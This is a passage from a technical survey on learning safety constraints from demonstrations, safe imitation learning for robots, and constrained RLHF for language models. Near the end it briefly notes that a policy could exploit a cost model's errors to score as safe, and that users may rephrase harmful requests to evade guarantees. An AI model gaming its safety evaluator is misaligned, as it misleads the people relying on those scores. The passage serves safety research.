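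Anwar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. Both could earn more reward by moving backwards, but the region more than 3 units behind the origin was forbidden. The method reached the expert's performance on both robots, as did a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning that adds $\log\zeta$ to the known reward. They then transferred the constraint each method had learned on the ant to a simple point robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only agents with the constraint from the new method matched the expert. Agents with the variant's constraint never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rule, apparently because the variant had forbidden too much. The true constraint was a straight boundary on position, which is easy to transfer.

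### Limits that the expert sometimes exceeds

Both methods assume a hard ban. Gaurav and colleagues (2023) extended constraint inference to soft limits. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists their algorithm among those for continuous, random environments. The learner looks for a cost function under which the expert's expected total cost stays within the limit, while policies that earn more reward exceed it. Doubling both the cost and the limit leaves the constraint unchanged, so one of them must be fixed in advance.

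Soft limits are harder to identify. Suppose the operator crosses the landing in one run out of ten, which rules out a ban. An operator with a limit of 0.09 on the expected cost would behave this way, but so would one who has no limit, chooses with $\beta = 1$, and dislikes each step on the landing as much as losing a reward of 3.44. Only a change of reward can distinguish the two. If a bonus raises the landing route's value from 9 to 12, the operator with the limit still crosses in 10% of runs, whereas the one without a limit crosses in 69%.

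### Several tasks, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations of several tasks provide such changes. They also help with the cellar, since an operator who delivers a parcel there shows that it is allowed. Kim and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as a game, which Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe. For each of $K$ tasks, one player trains a policy $\pi_k$ that maximises the task's known reward under the present constraint. The other player then picks the cost that penalises these policies most, relative to the experts' policies $\pi_k^E$:

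$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_k^E)\big].$$

The policies in this formula are averages over all rounds so far. Because the same cost has to fit every task, it can't account for a place the expert avoids in one task by forbidding something the expert uses in another.

With only one task, a separate method for inferring constraints may be unnecessary. A Lagrangian method maximises $r - \lambda c$, so if $r$ is known, finding $-\lambda c$ amounts to finding a correction to the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, can do this. Qadri and colleagues report that Hugessen and colleagues (2024) found that, for certain classes of constraints, single-task inference reduces to inverse reinforcement learning, which is simpler to implement. The imitation variant's success with the original ant and half-cheetah is consistent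 with this.

The reduction fails for soft limits, just as the correct multiplier did not single out the delivery robot's coin toss. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the agent may take each action at most half the time. The only permitted policy is to choose between them with a fair coin, but any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to always take the first action.

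A single penalty also can't represent a limit that several tasks share. In the delivery building, a penalty of 1 per discounted step on the landing makes the two routes equally good when the landing is worth 9. When it is worth 12, the penalty has to be 4.33. A robot that learned the penalty from the first task would cross the landing on every run of the second.

### Mixing safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues propose a method that works without a known reward. It assumes only that the demonstrators all stayed within the same limits on expected cumulative cost, even if they pursued their goals badly. The designer supplies features of states and actions, and each policy $\pi$ has a vector $\mathbf f(\pi)$ of expected discounted feature totals. Every unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, so the $j$-th limit has the form $\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi) \le \xi_j$, where $\phi_j$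 contains the weights and $\xi_j$ is the threshold.

Now let $\pi$ be any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, $\mathbf f(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Then

$$\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_i) \le \sum_i w_i\,\xi_j = \xi_j.$$

This holds for every $j$, although the learner is given neither $\phi_j$ nor $\xi_j$. The weighted averages form the convex hull of the demonstrations. Each flat face of the hull gives a linear constraint, so the learner can optimise a new reward inside the hull with any CMDP algorithm.

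Suppose three operators spend these average numbers of steps per run on the landing and in a quiet zone: (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). A policy with averages of (1, 1) is safe, because (1, 1) is a weighted average of the three points, with weight one half on the second and one quarter on each of the others. No such weighting gives (1.5, 2), so a policy with those averages lies outside the convex hull of the three points. If the true rule is "at most 2 steps on the landing and at most 4 in the quiet zone", the policy is allowed. If the rule instead lowers the limit for one area as steps in the other increase, the policy may break it. Lindner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe.

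If the demonstrators are optimal for rewards that are linear in the features, some policies outside the hull are certainly unsafe. Suppose crossing the landing is the only feature, one operator never crosses it and another crosses in 10% of runs, and neither is indifferent to crossing. The second operator evidently gains from crossing and would have crossed more often if the limit allowed it, so policies that cross in more than 10% of runs are unsafe. With more features, there is usually a region between the hull and the policies known to be unsafe where the demonstrations don't show whether a policy is safe.

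Many demonstrators may be needed before the hull contains the best policies. If the true safe set has ten corners, the theorem for optimal demonstrators requires about 1,060 of them to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no reward is lost on a new task. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The learner also has to estimate the feature totals from runs, and the published sample size for this appears too small. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which squares the amount by which each run can change the estimate, but the proof leaves out the squaring. With two features, one cost, three demonstrators, $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the published formula gives about 1,640 runs per demonstrator. Including the squares raises this to about 82,000.

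In 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to certain cells, the method's policies were consistently safe, while three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, including one that was given the rewards, produced unsafe policies. In a driving simulator, the method learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car used a default controller that waits in front of the intersection. Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

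### Mixing under constraints on single runs

The proof relies on costs that add up over time and are averaged over runs, so it fails for a rule about whole trajectories. Suppose that, in the example of the two junctions where the robot may not turn the same way twice, the paths from the first junction rejoin before the second. One operator always turns left and then right, and the other always turns right and then left. A robot that tosses a coin at each junction has the average of their occupancy measures, so it lies in the hull whatever the features are, but it breaks the rule in half of its runs.

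Chance constraints have the same problem, because an operator whose violations all occur in 1% of runs can have the same occupancy measure as a robot whose violations are spread across most of its runs.

A stricter kind of mixing preserves chance constraints. If the robot picks one demonstrator at random before each run and follows that policy throughout, its failure probability is the average of the demonstrators' failure probabilities. Even this doesn't preserve a limit on CVaR. Suppose one policy costs 50 in 2% of runs, another costs 20 in 10% of runs, and neither costs anything otherwise. Each has a 95% CVaR of 20, but choosing between them with equal probability gives a 95% CVaR of 26.

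The original method does work for a complete ban on certain states. A policy in the hull visits only states that some demonstrator visits, so it never enters a state that all of them avoid. Other rules require adding memory to the state, such as the first turn or a failure flag, and including it in the features. But setting a failure flag requires knowing the unsafe set, which is what the learner is trying to find.

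### The wall and the braking distance

Even with perfect data, demonstrations may not reveal where the hazard itself is. A careful driver travelling at 20 m/s in a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stays at least 25 m from a wall. The demonstrations therefore contain neither crashes nor states from which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that avoiding only the wall and avoiding all the states that lead inevitably to a crash give the same optimal policies, so a learner cannot tell from demonstrations which rule the driver follows. They argue that the learner recovers the complement of the feasible set, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube.

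In their theorem, the learner first trains a policy without any constraint and then the best classifier between its states and the expert's:

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

This is infinite in every state the expert never visits. The proof assumes the expert gets a bonus for randomness, which makes it visit every state from which it can stay safe, so only the doomed states are left unvisited. That assumption also removes the ambiguity about the cellar, which remains in real demonstrations. If the expert skips a safe state, the classifier forbids that state too.

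Qadri and colleagues tested the claim with Kim and colleagues' algorithm on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could change speed and direction quickly, and the other was sluggish. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the set of doomed states that a numerical solver computed, and this set was larger for the sluggish car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations rarely covered.

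A constraint learned from one robot can therefore be wrong for another. At 20 m/s, a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, while the car needs 25 m. If the car learns from the truck, it keeps 50 m away, twice the distance it needs. If the truck learns from the car, the result depends on how the designer uses the constraint. The truck is safe if it treats the states from which the car cannot avoid a crash as a new unsafe set and works out how to avoid them with its own brakes, because it then starts braking at 50 m. But a safety filter that uses the car's constraint as the truck's feasible set lets the truck approach to 30 m at full speed, and the truck crashes because it can no longer stop in time.

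According to Qadri and colleagues, earlier studies often used agile robots, for which the doomed states and the actual hazard nearly coincide. This may have given the impression that the learned constraint marks the hazard itself. They suggest learning from several robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids, but they have not tested this. With the car and the truck, this method would still forbid everything closer than 25 m at 20 m/s, because no demonstrator can brake harder than the car.

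They also suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. The convex-hull method is similar, since a limit on feature totals means the same thing for any robot. In the driving simulator, the method's policies stayed safe when Lindner and colleagues replaced defensive surrounding drivers with aggressive ones. However, a new robot may have no policy whose feature totals lie inside the hull.

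## Imitating an expert within safety limits

A learner can also skip the rule and copy the expert's actions, as behaviour cloning does, but the copy of a safe expert can be unsafe. Suppose that at each step a cloned policy has a 1% chance of leaving the states the expert's runs cover, and that it never returns. Then $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of 100-step runs leave those states, and the demonstrations contain no example of what to do next.

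Errors compound because once the robot leaves the familiar states, it stays outside them for the rest of the run. If it has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, it spends an average of 4.9 steps outside them in a 100-step run and 18.8 in a 200-step run, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the time outside.

Small errors in familiar states can also be dangerous. Suppose a driver 26 m from a wall at 20 m/s brakes steadily at 7.8 m/s² and stops 36 cm short. A copy that brakes at 8.0 m/s² stops 1 m short, but one that brakes at 7.6 m/s² hits the wall. Both copies are off by 0.2 m/s², so the usual squared error is the same for both.

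A policy that clones a safe expert can still break safety limits. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) tested this in simulated car racing. Their expert never left the track when a safety filter corrected its actions, but a network that cloned the filtered expert broke the limits in 6.7% of episodes. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) tested cloning on a real mobile robot. The robot cloned only slow, careful runs by a human operator, but it was still too close to an obstacle in 3.8% of its time steps.

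The remedies depend on what the designer can supply besides ordinary demonstrations:

| What the designer has | What the method restricts | Limit on a total cost? |
|---|---|---|
| A test for safe actions | Each action in the training states | No |
| An expert on call | How much likelier any event becomes than under the expert | No |
| The task reward, but no limits | The estimated value of unfamiliar states | No limit, but penalties add up with the reward |
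| The expert's states without actions | The change in a learned safety margin at each step | No |
| Examples of bad runs | A learned cost | Yes |
| Separate careful and fast runs | Which actions the robot may take in which states | Yes, a limit of zero |
| The policy's own camera processing | The positions from which the robot may act | No |

### When the limits are known

Cao and Borrelli assume that the designer can project any proposed action onto the nearest safe one, as a safety filter does. They use the projection during training, so that the network can run without a filter afterwards. Each round has one ordinary imitation step followed by a block of safety steps. In a safety step, the algorithm projects the network's own action $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ in each training state onto the safe set $\mathcal C(s_i)$ and moves the network towards the result by reducing

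$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\pi_\theta(s_i) - \hat a_i\big\|^2, \qquad \hat a_i = \text{the point of } \mathcal C(s_i) \text{ nearest to } \pi_\theta(s_i).$$

The obvious alternative is to add this distance to the imitation loss as a penalty with weight $\lambda$. Suppose a robot 1 m from a wall may move at most 0.2 m, but the demonstrator moved 0.5 m. The combined loss is smallest at a move of $(0.5 + 0.2\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ m, which exceeds the limit at every finite $\lambda$. The move is 22.7 cm at $\lambda = 10$ and 20.3 cm at $\lambda = 100$. Now suppose that training instead alternates between imitation steps, which each close a tenth of the gap to the demonstration, and safety steps, which each halve the excess over the limit. With one safety step per round, the robot settles at 2.7 cm over the limit, and with five, at 0.1 cm. If the number of safety steps per round grows with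 the logarithm of the number of rounds, the excess tends to zero.

A real network can't adjust its action in one state without affecting its actions in others, because all states share the same weights. Cao and Borrelli prove that the actions in the training states still become safe in the limit if every safety step moves them mostly towards their projections. The proof doesn't cover states outside the training data, where a cloned policy is most likely to fail.

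They tested the trained networks without a filter, from 120 starting positions for each of three to six training seeds. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

| Method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
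| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, best weight ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 10$ | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps, $\lambda = 10$ | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

In the last row, $\lambda$ scales the size of the safety steps and has to be large enough. With $\lambda$ at 1 or less, the alternating method had violations in 12.7% of episodes, compared with 9.1% for the penalty method at the same values. The alternating method also needs more computation, with up to eight safety steps per imitation step. When the penalty method got the same number of safety updates at $\lambda = 10$, its violation rate was 5.7%.

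Cao and Borrelli concede that the theorem does not explain the result. The filter would have changed only 6–7.5% of the actions in the safety steps, and around nine tenths of the resulting change in the network's output occurred in states that needed no correction. The improvement came through the training data. They collect data with DAgger, a method in which the learner increasingly drives by itself and the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. When they trained a new network by plain cloning on the data from the alternating method, 3.6% of episodes had a violation, compared with 30.6% on the data from plain cloning.

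Known limits can also contradict each other. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car has to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, which breaks a comfort limit of 8 m/s². A method that gives both limits equal weight brakes at 9 m/s² and violates both. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya rank the limits instead in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026). Their method combines Lagrange multipliers with quadratic penalties, and the penalty on the less important limit shrinks relative to the penalty on the more important one as training proceeds. For convex problems, they prove that the result satisfies the more important limit exactly, then violates the other as little as possible, and imitates the expert only as far as those two priorities allow.

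In a toy driving simulation, the expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of cases. The ranked method had no collisions, and equal weights gave a collision rate of 14%. The acceleration limit alone gave 31%, making the copy more dangerous than the expert, because the car could no longer brake hard enough. The theorem assumes convexity, which does not hold for a neural network's weights, so it is only a rough guide to this experiment.

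### When an expert can answer questions

DAgger reduces compounding errors because the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. But the expert labels a state only after the learner has reached it, which is too late if the state is unsafe. According to *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026), SafeDAgger adds expert interventions when the learner's run becomes unsafe. The paper calls the method impractical for autonomous robots because somebody has to supervise every run.

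How often the robot must ask depends on how much extra risk the designer accepts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bounded how much likelier a rare event becomes under an imitator than under its demonstrator. A simplified case shows how such a bound can arise. After a history $h$, let the robot choose action $a$ by itself with a probability $p(a \mid h)$ that never exceeds the expert's probability $\pi_E(a \mid h)$. With the remaining probability $q(h) = 1 - \sum_a p(a \mid h)$, it asks the expert and does what the expert would do. The total probability of the action is then

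$$p(a \mid h) + q(h)\,\pi_E(a \mid h) \;\le\; \big(1+q(h)\big)\,\pi_E(a \mid h).$$

The environment responds in the same way whoever chose the action. If $q(h)$ is at most $\bar q$ at each of $T$ steps, every event $B$ therefore satisfies

$$\Pr_{\text{robot}}(B) \;\le\; (1+\bar q)^T\,\Pr_{\text{expert}}(B).$$

With a 1% chance of asking at each of 100 steps, the factor is 2.7. If the expert falls in one run out of 10,000, the robot falls in at most 2.7 runs out of 10,000. The cloned policy at the start of this section also had a 1% chance of trouble per step, but nobody took over when trouble occurred. The bound covers every event, so the designer doesn't have to specify which ones are dangerous.

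The bound is useless for a robot that asks the expert often. At $\bar q = 0.1$, the factor is about 13,800, even though a robot that always asked would be exactly as safe as the expert. The robot also has to know a lower bound on the probability that the expert takes each action. It could keep a set of plausible expert policies and use the smallest probability that any of them gives to the action, but if the expert's real policy isn't in the set, the guarantee no longer holds. The bound also doesn't protect against dangers that are common when the expert is in control.

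### When nobody has stated the limits

Without a safety test or an available expert, the learner can treat unfamiliar states as possibly unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that builds this pessimism into the estimated values of actions. SafeQIL learns from safe demonstrations, the task reward and practice in the environment, without inferring a constraint. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and in unfamiliar states the learner receives a negative safety reward of $\ln \phi(s)$ instead of the task reward. The training loss also penalises any value in an unfamiliar state that exceeds the value at the most similar demonstrated state.

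In the delivery building, the operator always takes the corridor. Delivering from the landing is worth 10, and continuing from the first corridor section is worth 9. If that section is the demonstrated state most similar to the landing, the cap lowers the landing's value to 9. Both routes are then worth 8.1 from the mail room, and the negative safety reward makes the corridor the better choice. The same cap and negative reward would apply to a harmless shortcut that the operator never used.

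Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, none of which incurred any cost. The table compares SafeQIL to the same learning algorithm without constraints and to adversarial imitation, in which the classifier supplies the whole reward.

| Task | Human: return | Unconstrained: return | Cost | Adversarial imitation: return | Cost | SafeQIL: return | Cost |
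|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 11.4 | 27.5 | 49.2 | 7.2 | 44.8 | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| Point, circle | 24.3 | 58.8 | 392.2 | 11.9 | 34.0 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Car, button | 14.1 | 19.5 | 299.3 | 0.1 | 98.2 | −3.8 | 70.1 |
| Car, push | 7.5 | 1.5 | 245.4 | 0.8 | 88.0 | −0.6 | 57.2 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than either alternative on all four tasks, but its cost was still far above the demonstrators' cost of zero. Its return was also negative on the two car tasks. These are average total costs, so they don't show how many episodes had no violations.

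The evidence for the cap is weak. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the point-goal task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, although it varied much more between training seeds. They prove that unfamiliar actions have lower values when the classifier outputs yes or no, but note that this isn't guaranteed when it outputs probabilities. The published formula for finding the most similar state minimises cosine similarity, which would select the least similar one, so it probably contains a sign error.

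SafeQIL needs the expert's actions and a reward. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use only the states the expert passes through. Their method is a version of generative adversarial imitation learning in which the classifier has to take the form of a barrier condition, with a learned safety margin $h$:

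$$D(s,s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha\big(h(s)\big).$$

With $\alpha(h) = 0.2h$, a step that reduces the margin $h$ from 1.0 to 0.8 scores 0, and one that reduces it from 1.0 to 0.5 scores −0.3. Training pushes $h$ above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the learner's. The learner then uses the score as its reward.

The method therefore assumes that everything the expert does is safe and everything the learner does is unsafe. As the learner improves, the two sets of states overlap, and training pushes $h$ both up and down at the same states. The method also doesn't check that the robot always has an action that satisfies the barrier condition, so the learned function lacks the safety guarantee of a true barrier. Vishwakarma and colleagues also warn that the method can suppress safe behaviour when the demonstrations show only a few of the valid strategies.

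They trained a small car in simulation with randomly placed obstacles and then ran it on the real floor five times in each of four layouts.

| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation, learned policy | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same with a learned barrier | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Adversarial imitation, planner | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same with a learned barrier | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

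The planner simulates possible routes and compares their scores, so it can use the barrier directly. With the barrier, the learned policy also avoided collisions, but it hardly ever reached its destination. In the simulated test with an unfamiliar wall, all three barrier versions had no collisions. One ordinary adversarial method also had none, which Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute to the structure of its reward.

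### When there are examples of bad runs

Recordings of human driving include people running red lights. A learner can use these unsafe demonstrations to learn what to avoid, without further practice in the environment. SafeDICE starts with a large unlabelled set of demonstrations and a small set of unsafe ones. It estimates the occupancy measure of the safe demonstrations, then clones the recorded actions with weights that match this estimate.

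If the collection contains only two kinds of run, and a fraction $\alpha$ of it is bad, the safe part follows by subtraction:

$$\rho_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{all}} - \alpha\,\rho_{\text{bad}}}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose 40% of the runs are bad, and these runs, and no others, cross the landing, spending 9% of their discounted time there. The landing then takes up 3.6% of the discounted time in the whole collection, and the subtraction leaves exactly zero time on it. If the collection also contains runs that only clip a wet patch, they stay in the remainder and the robot copies them. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) raise this objection to SafeDICE in *OSIL*, since real runs have every degree of cost.

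Their own method, OSIL, learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. It compares a bad run with a run from the collection and models the probability that the bad one has the higher total cost $C$ as

$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_{\text{bad}})}}{e^{C(\tau_{\text{bad}})} + e^{C(\tau_{\text{all}})}}.$$

With totals of 6 and 4, this is 88%, and training pushes it towards 100%. Some runs in the collection are just as bad, so the comparison is sometimes wrong, but it is right on average. OSIL then clones the collection subject to a limit on the expected total of the learned cost. This is an ordinary cumulative limit, so a policy can still meet it with one terrible run among many good ones.

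In practice, the algorithm adds the policy's expected cost to the cloning loss, with a weight that depends on how that cost compares with the cost of the recorded actions. If the policy's expected cost is higher by 1, the weight is 2.7 times its base value, and if it is lower by 1, the weight is 0.37 times that value. This rule doesn't use the designer's limit on cost, which would be hard to choose anyway because the learned cost has no natural unit.

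On six simulated tasks, OSIL's average cost was about as low as that of a method given the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best alternative. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks, but it assumes the data has no intermediate runs, and the test data included them. With 5 bad runs instead of 50, OSIL became less safe but still outperformed the other methods. OSIL also depends on a large collection of runs that all perform the task well.

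DexDICE, the method of Seo and colleagues, doesn't need runs that are both safe and fast. It takes a few careful runs, a few fast ones and a larger unlabelled collection. With $\rho_S$ for the careful runs and $\rho_P$ for the fast ones, it solves

$$\min_\rho\; \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ wherever }\; \rho_S(s,a) = 0.$$

The constraint restricts which actions the robot may take in each state, but not how often it takes them. Suppose the careful operator takes the slow corridor in 19 runs out of 20 and the faster loading bay in the remaining one, while the fast operator divides her runs between the loading bay and the landing. DexDICE then sends the robot through the loading bay every time. A limit on the KL divergence from the careful runs would make the robot use the corridor more often.

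This is also a cumulative limit, with a cost of 1 for every pair outside the careful runs and a limit of zero. Because the limit is zero, it avoids the averaging problems of OSIL's limit. It still can't express a rule about the order of events, because the robot may combine permitted steps from different runs in a forbidden order.

A finite set of runs isn't enough to determine exactly which pairs are permitted. DexDICE trains a classifier to separate the careful runs from the collection and sets its threshold to reject about 1% of the careful pairs. Seo and colleagues prove that if the classifier's error is small and the careful runs are safe, then with high probability an ideal policy confined to the accepted pairs never enters the unsafe region. The theorem doesn't apply to the trained policy, which draws its actions from a bell curve and so gives some probability to every action. Projecting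 each action onto the accepted set at run time brings the policy closer to meeting the theorem's conditions but can't guarantee that it meets them in general.

DexDICE, given ten careful and ten fast runs per task, kept its average cost within the limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks and had the best return among the safe methods on 19. Plain cloning of the fast runs met the limit on 5 tasks. A variant that penalised divergence from the careful runs met it on 32, but had the best return on only 9. The tests only required the average cost to stay within the limit, which is a looser requirement than the one in the formula.

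On the mobile robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in 16.9 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. The policy cloned from the careful runs reached the goal in eight trials and took 36 seconds. One operator recorded all 114 demonstrations with a joystick, including the ten careful and ten fast runs.

### Returning to familiar ground at run time

A designer who has a trained policy can leave it unchanged and keep the robot where the policy works. Ahmed and colleagues do this for robot arms that act on camera images. Their method requires the original demonstrations, access to the part of the network that processes images, and software that generates views from new camera positions. It tries positions near the demonstrated paths and scores each by whether the goal is in view and whether the network's internal representation of the image resembles those from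 the demonstrations. The score $h$ is positive only where both are true.

While the arm moves, a filter replaces the policy's velocity $u$ with the nearest velocity that satisfies $\nabla h(x)\cdot u \ge -\alpha h(x)$, so the arm slows down or turns back before it loses sight of the goal. The published formula reverses this inequality, which would push the arm out of the region at its edge and contradicts the condition the paper states earlier.

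On a real robot arm in an uncluttered scene, the filter raised one policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. In a simulated scene with a distracting object, it raised the rate from 48–52% to 78–80%. Ahmed and colleagues call the result an execution guarantee, which they define as the highest success rate the policy can attain, so a policy with this guarantee can still fail in about one run out of seven.

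The method also assumes that the arm can move in any direction at any moment. That is reasonable for a slow arm, but a car at 20 m/s can't turn back at the edge of a region. The only hazard $h$ measures is losing the goal, so an arm carrying an open jug can stay inside the region and still spill the contents.

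## Language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a complete response. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

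*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives harm a signal of its own. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, a reward model $r(x,y)$ scores helpfulness and a cost model $c(x,y)$ scores harm. Harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below. Training then solves a constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le 0,$$

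where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and the averages run over prompts and responses.

### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

Suppose a model's responses to 90 prompts cost $-1$ each and its responses to ten others cost 5 each. The average is $(-90+50)/100 = -0.4$, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. A limit of zero ruled out every violation for the delivery robot, but here harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. The multiplier doesn't correct this, because Safe RLHF updates it from a moving average of the costs, and it falls when that average is $-0.4$.

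Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the average limit as a relaxation that earlier work adopted to make the problem feasible.

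### A limit for every response

Peng and colleagues require $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model can give. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with its positive part, $c^+ = \max\{c, 0\}$. Because $c^+$ is never negative, its average is zero only if practically every response is safe. In the example, the average of $c^+$ is 0.5, so the model fails the requirement.

RePO uses the safe responses in each training batch only to improve helpfulness. For unsafe responses, it weights helpfulness by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises with the average of $c^+$ and never falls. It can't act as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, because Slater's condition fails at a limit of zero. Peng and colleagues cap $\lambda$, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a rare harmful response.

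They trained two models and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. Both of these methods limit the average cost, but SACPO learns directly from preferences. The table shows the share of safe responses according to the cost model and according to GPT-4.

| Training | Alpaca-7B: cost model | Alpaca-7B: GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B: cost model | Llama3.2-3B: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
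| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's responses had an average cost of $-12.5$, far below the limit of zero, yet 9.4% of them were unsafe. RePO reduced this to 3.9%. However, this evaluation used the same cost model that guided RePO's training, so a policy that exploited the cost model's errors would also score well. GPT-4 judged 28% of RePO's responses unsafe, though mostly on a different set of prompts.

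### High confidence in an average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that an average measured on a sample may be lower than the true one. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, first trains a model under a deliberately strict limit. It then scores the model's responses to $n$ held-out prompts and releases the model only if

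$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution and $\tau$ is the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The theorem says that the algorithm releases a model whose true average exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$.

The limit still applies to the average. Suppose the limit is zero and $\delta = 0.1$. If 100 prompts give 90 scores of $-1$ and ten of 5, the left-hand side is $-0.17$ and the model passes. With 20 prompts and the same proportions of scores, the left-hand side is 0.15 and the model fails. More data can therefore allow the release of a model that is harmful just as often.

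In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, this would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 to $-12$ on Llama3.2-3B, with one trial each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

The meaning of these limits is uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate the scores of harmful and harmless responses. Adding the same number to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged, so they don't determine where zero lies. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training. This assumption fails if users learn to rephrase harmful requests. According to *Conformal Policy Control*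 (2026), algorithms of this type can certify the solution they return but can't regulate a model that a third party has trained.

Like HC-RLHF, RAD is a successor to Safe RLHF that changes the constraint. It places a dominance condition on the distribution of costs (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026).

### A harm budget for each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, control what the model writes without changing its weights. Like Sootla and colleagues, they add the remaining budget to the state, and they subtract each token's harm cost from that budget.

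Their program, InferenceGuard, samples several blocks of tokens that could continue the response and keeps the best. A small network uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether each continuation will finish within the safety limit and how helpful the result will be. If no continuation looks safe, the program bans the tokens it has just tried at those positions and samples again. Working in blocks matters because a method that picks one token at a time can't go back once it has exceeded the limit.

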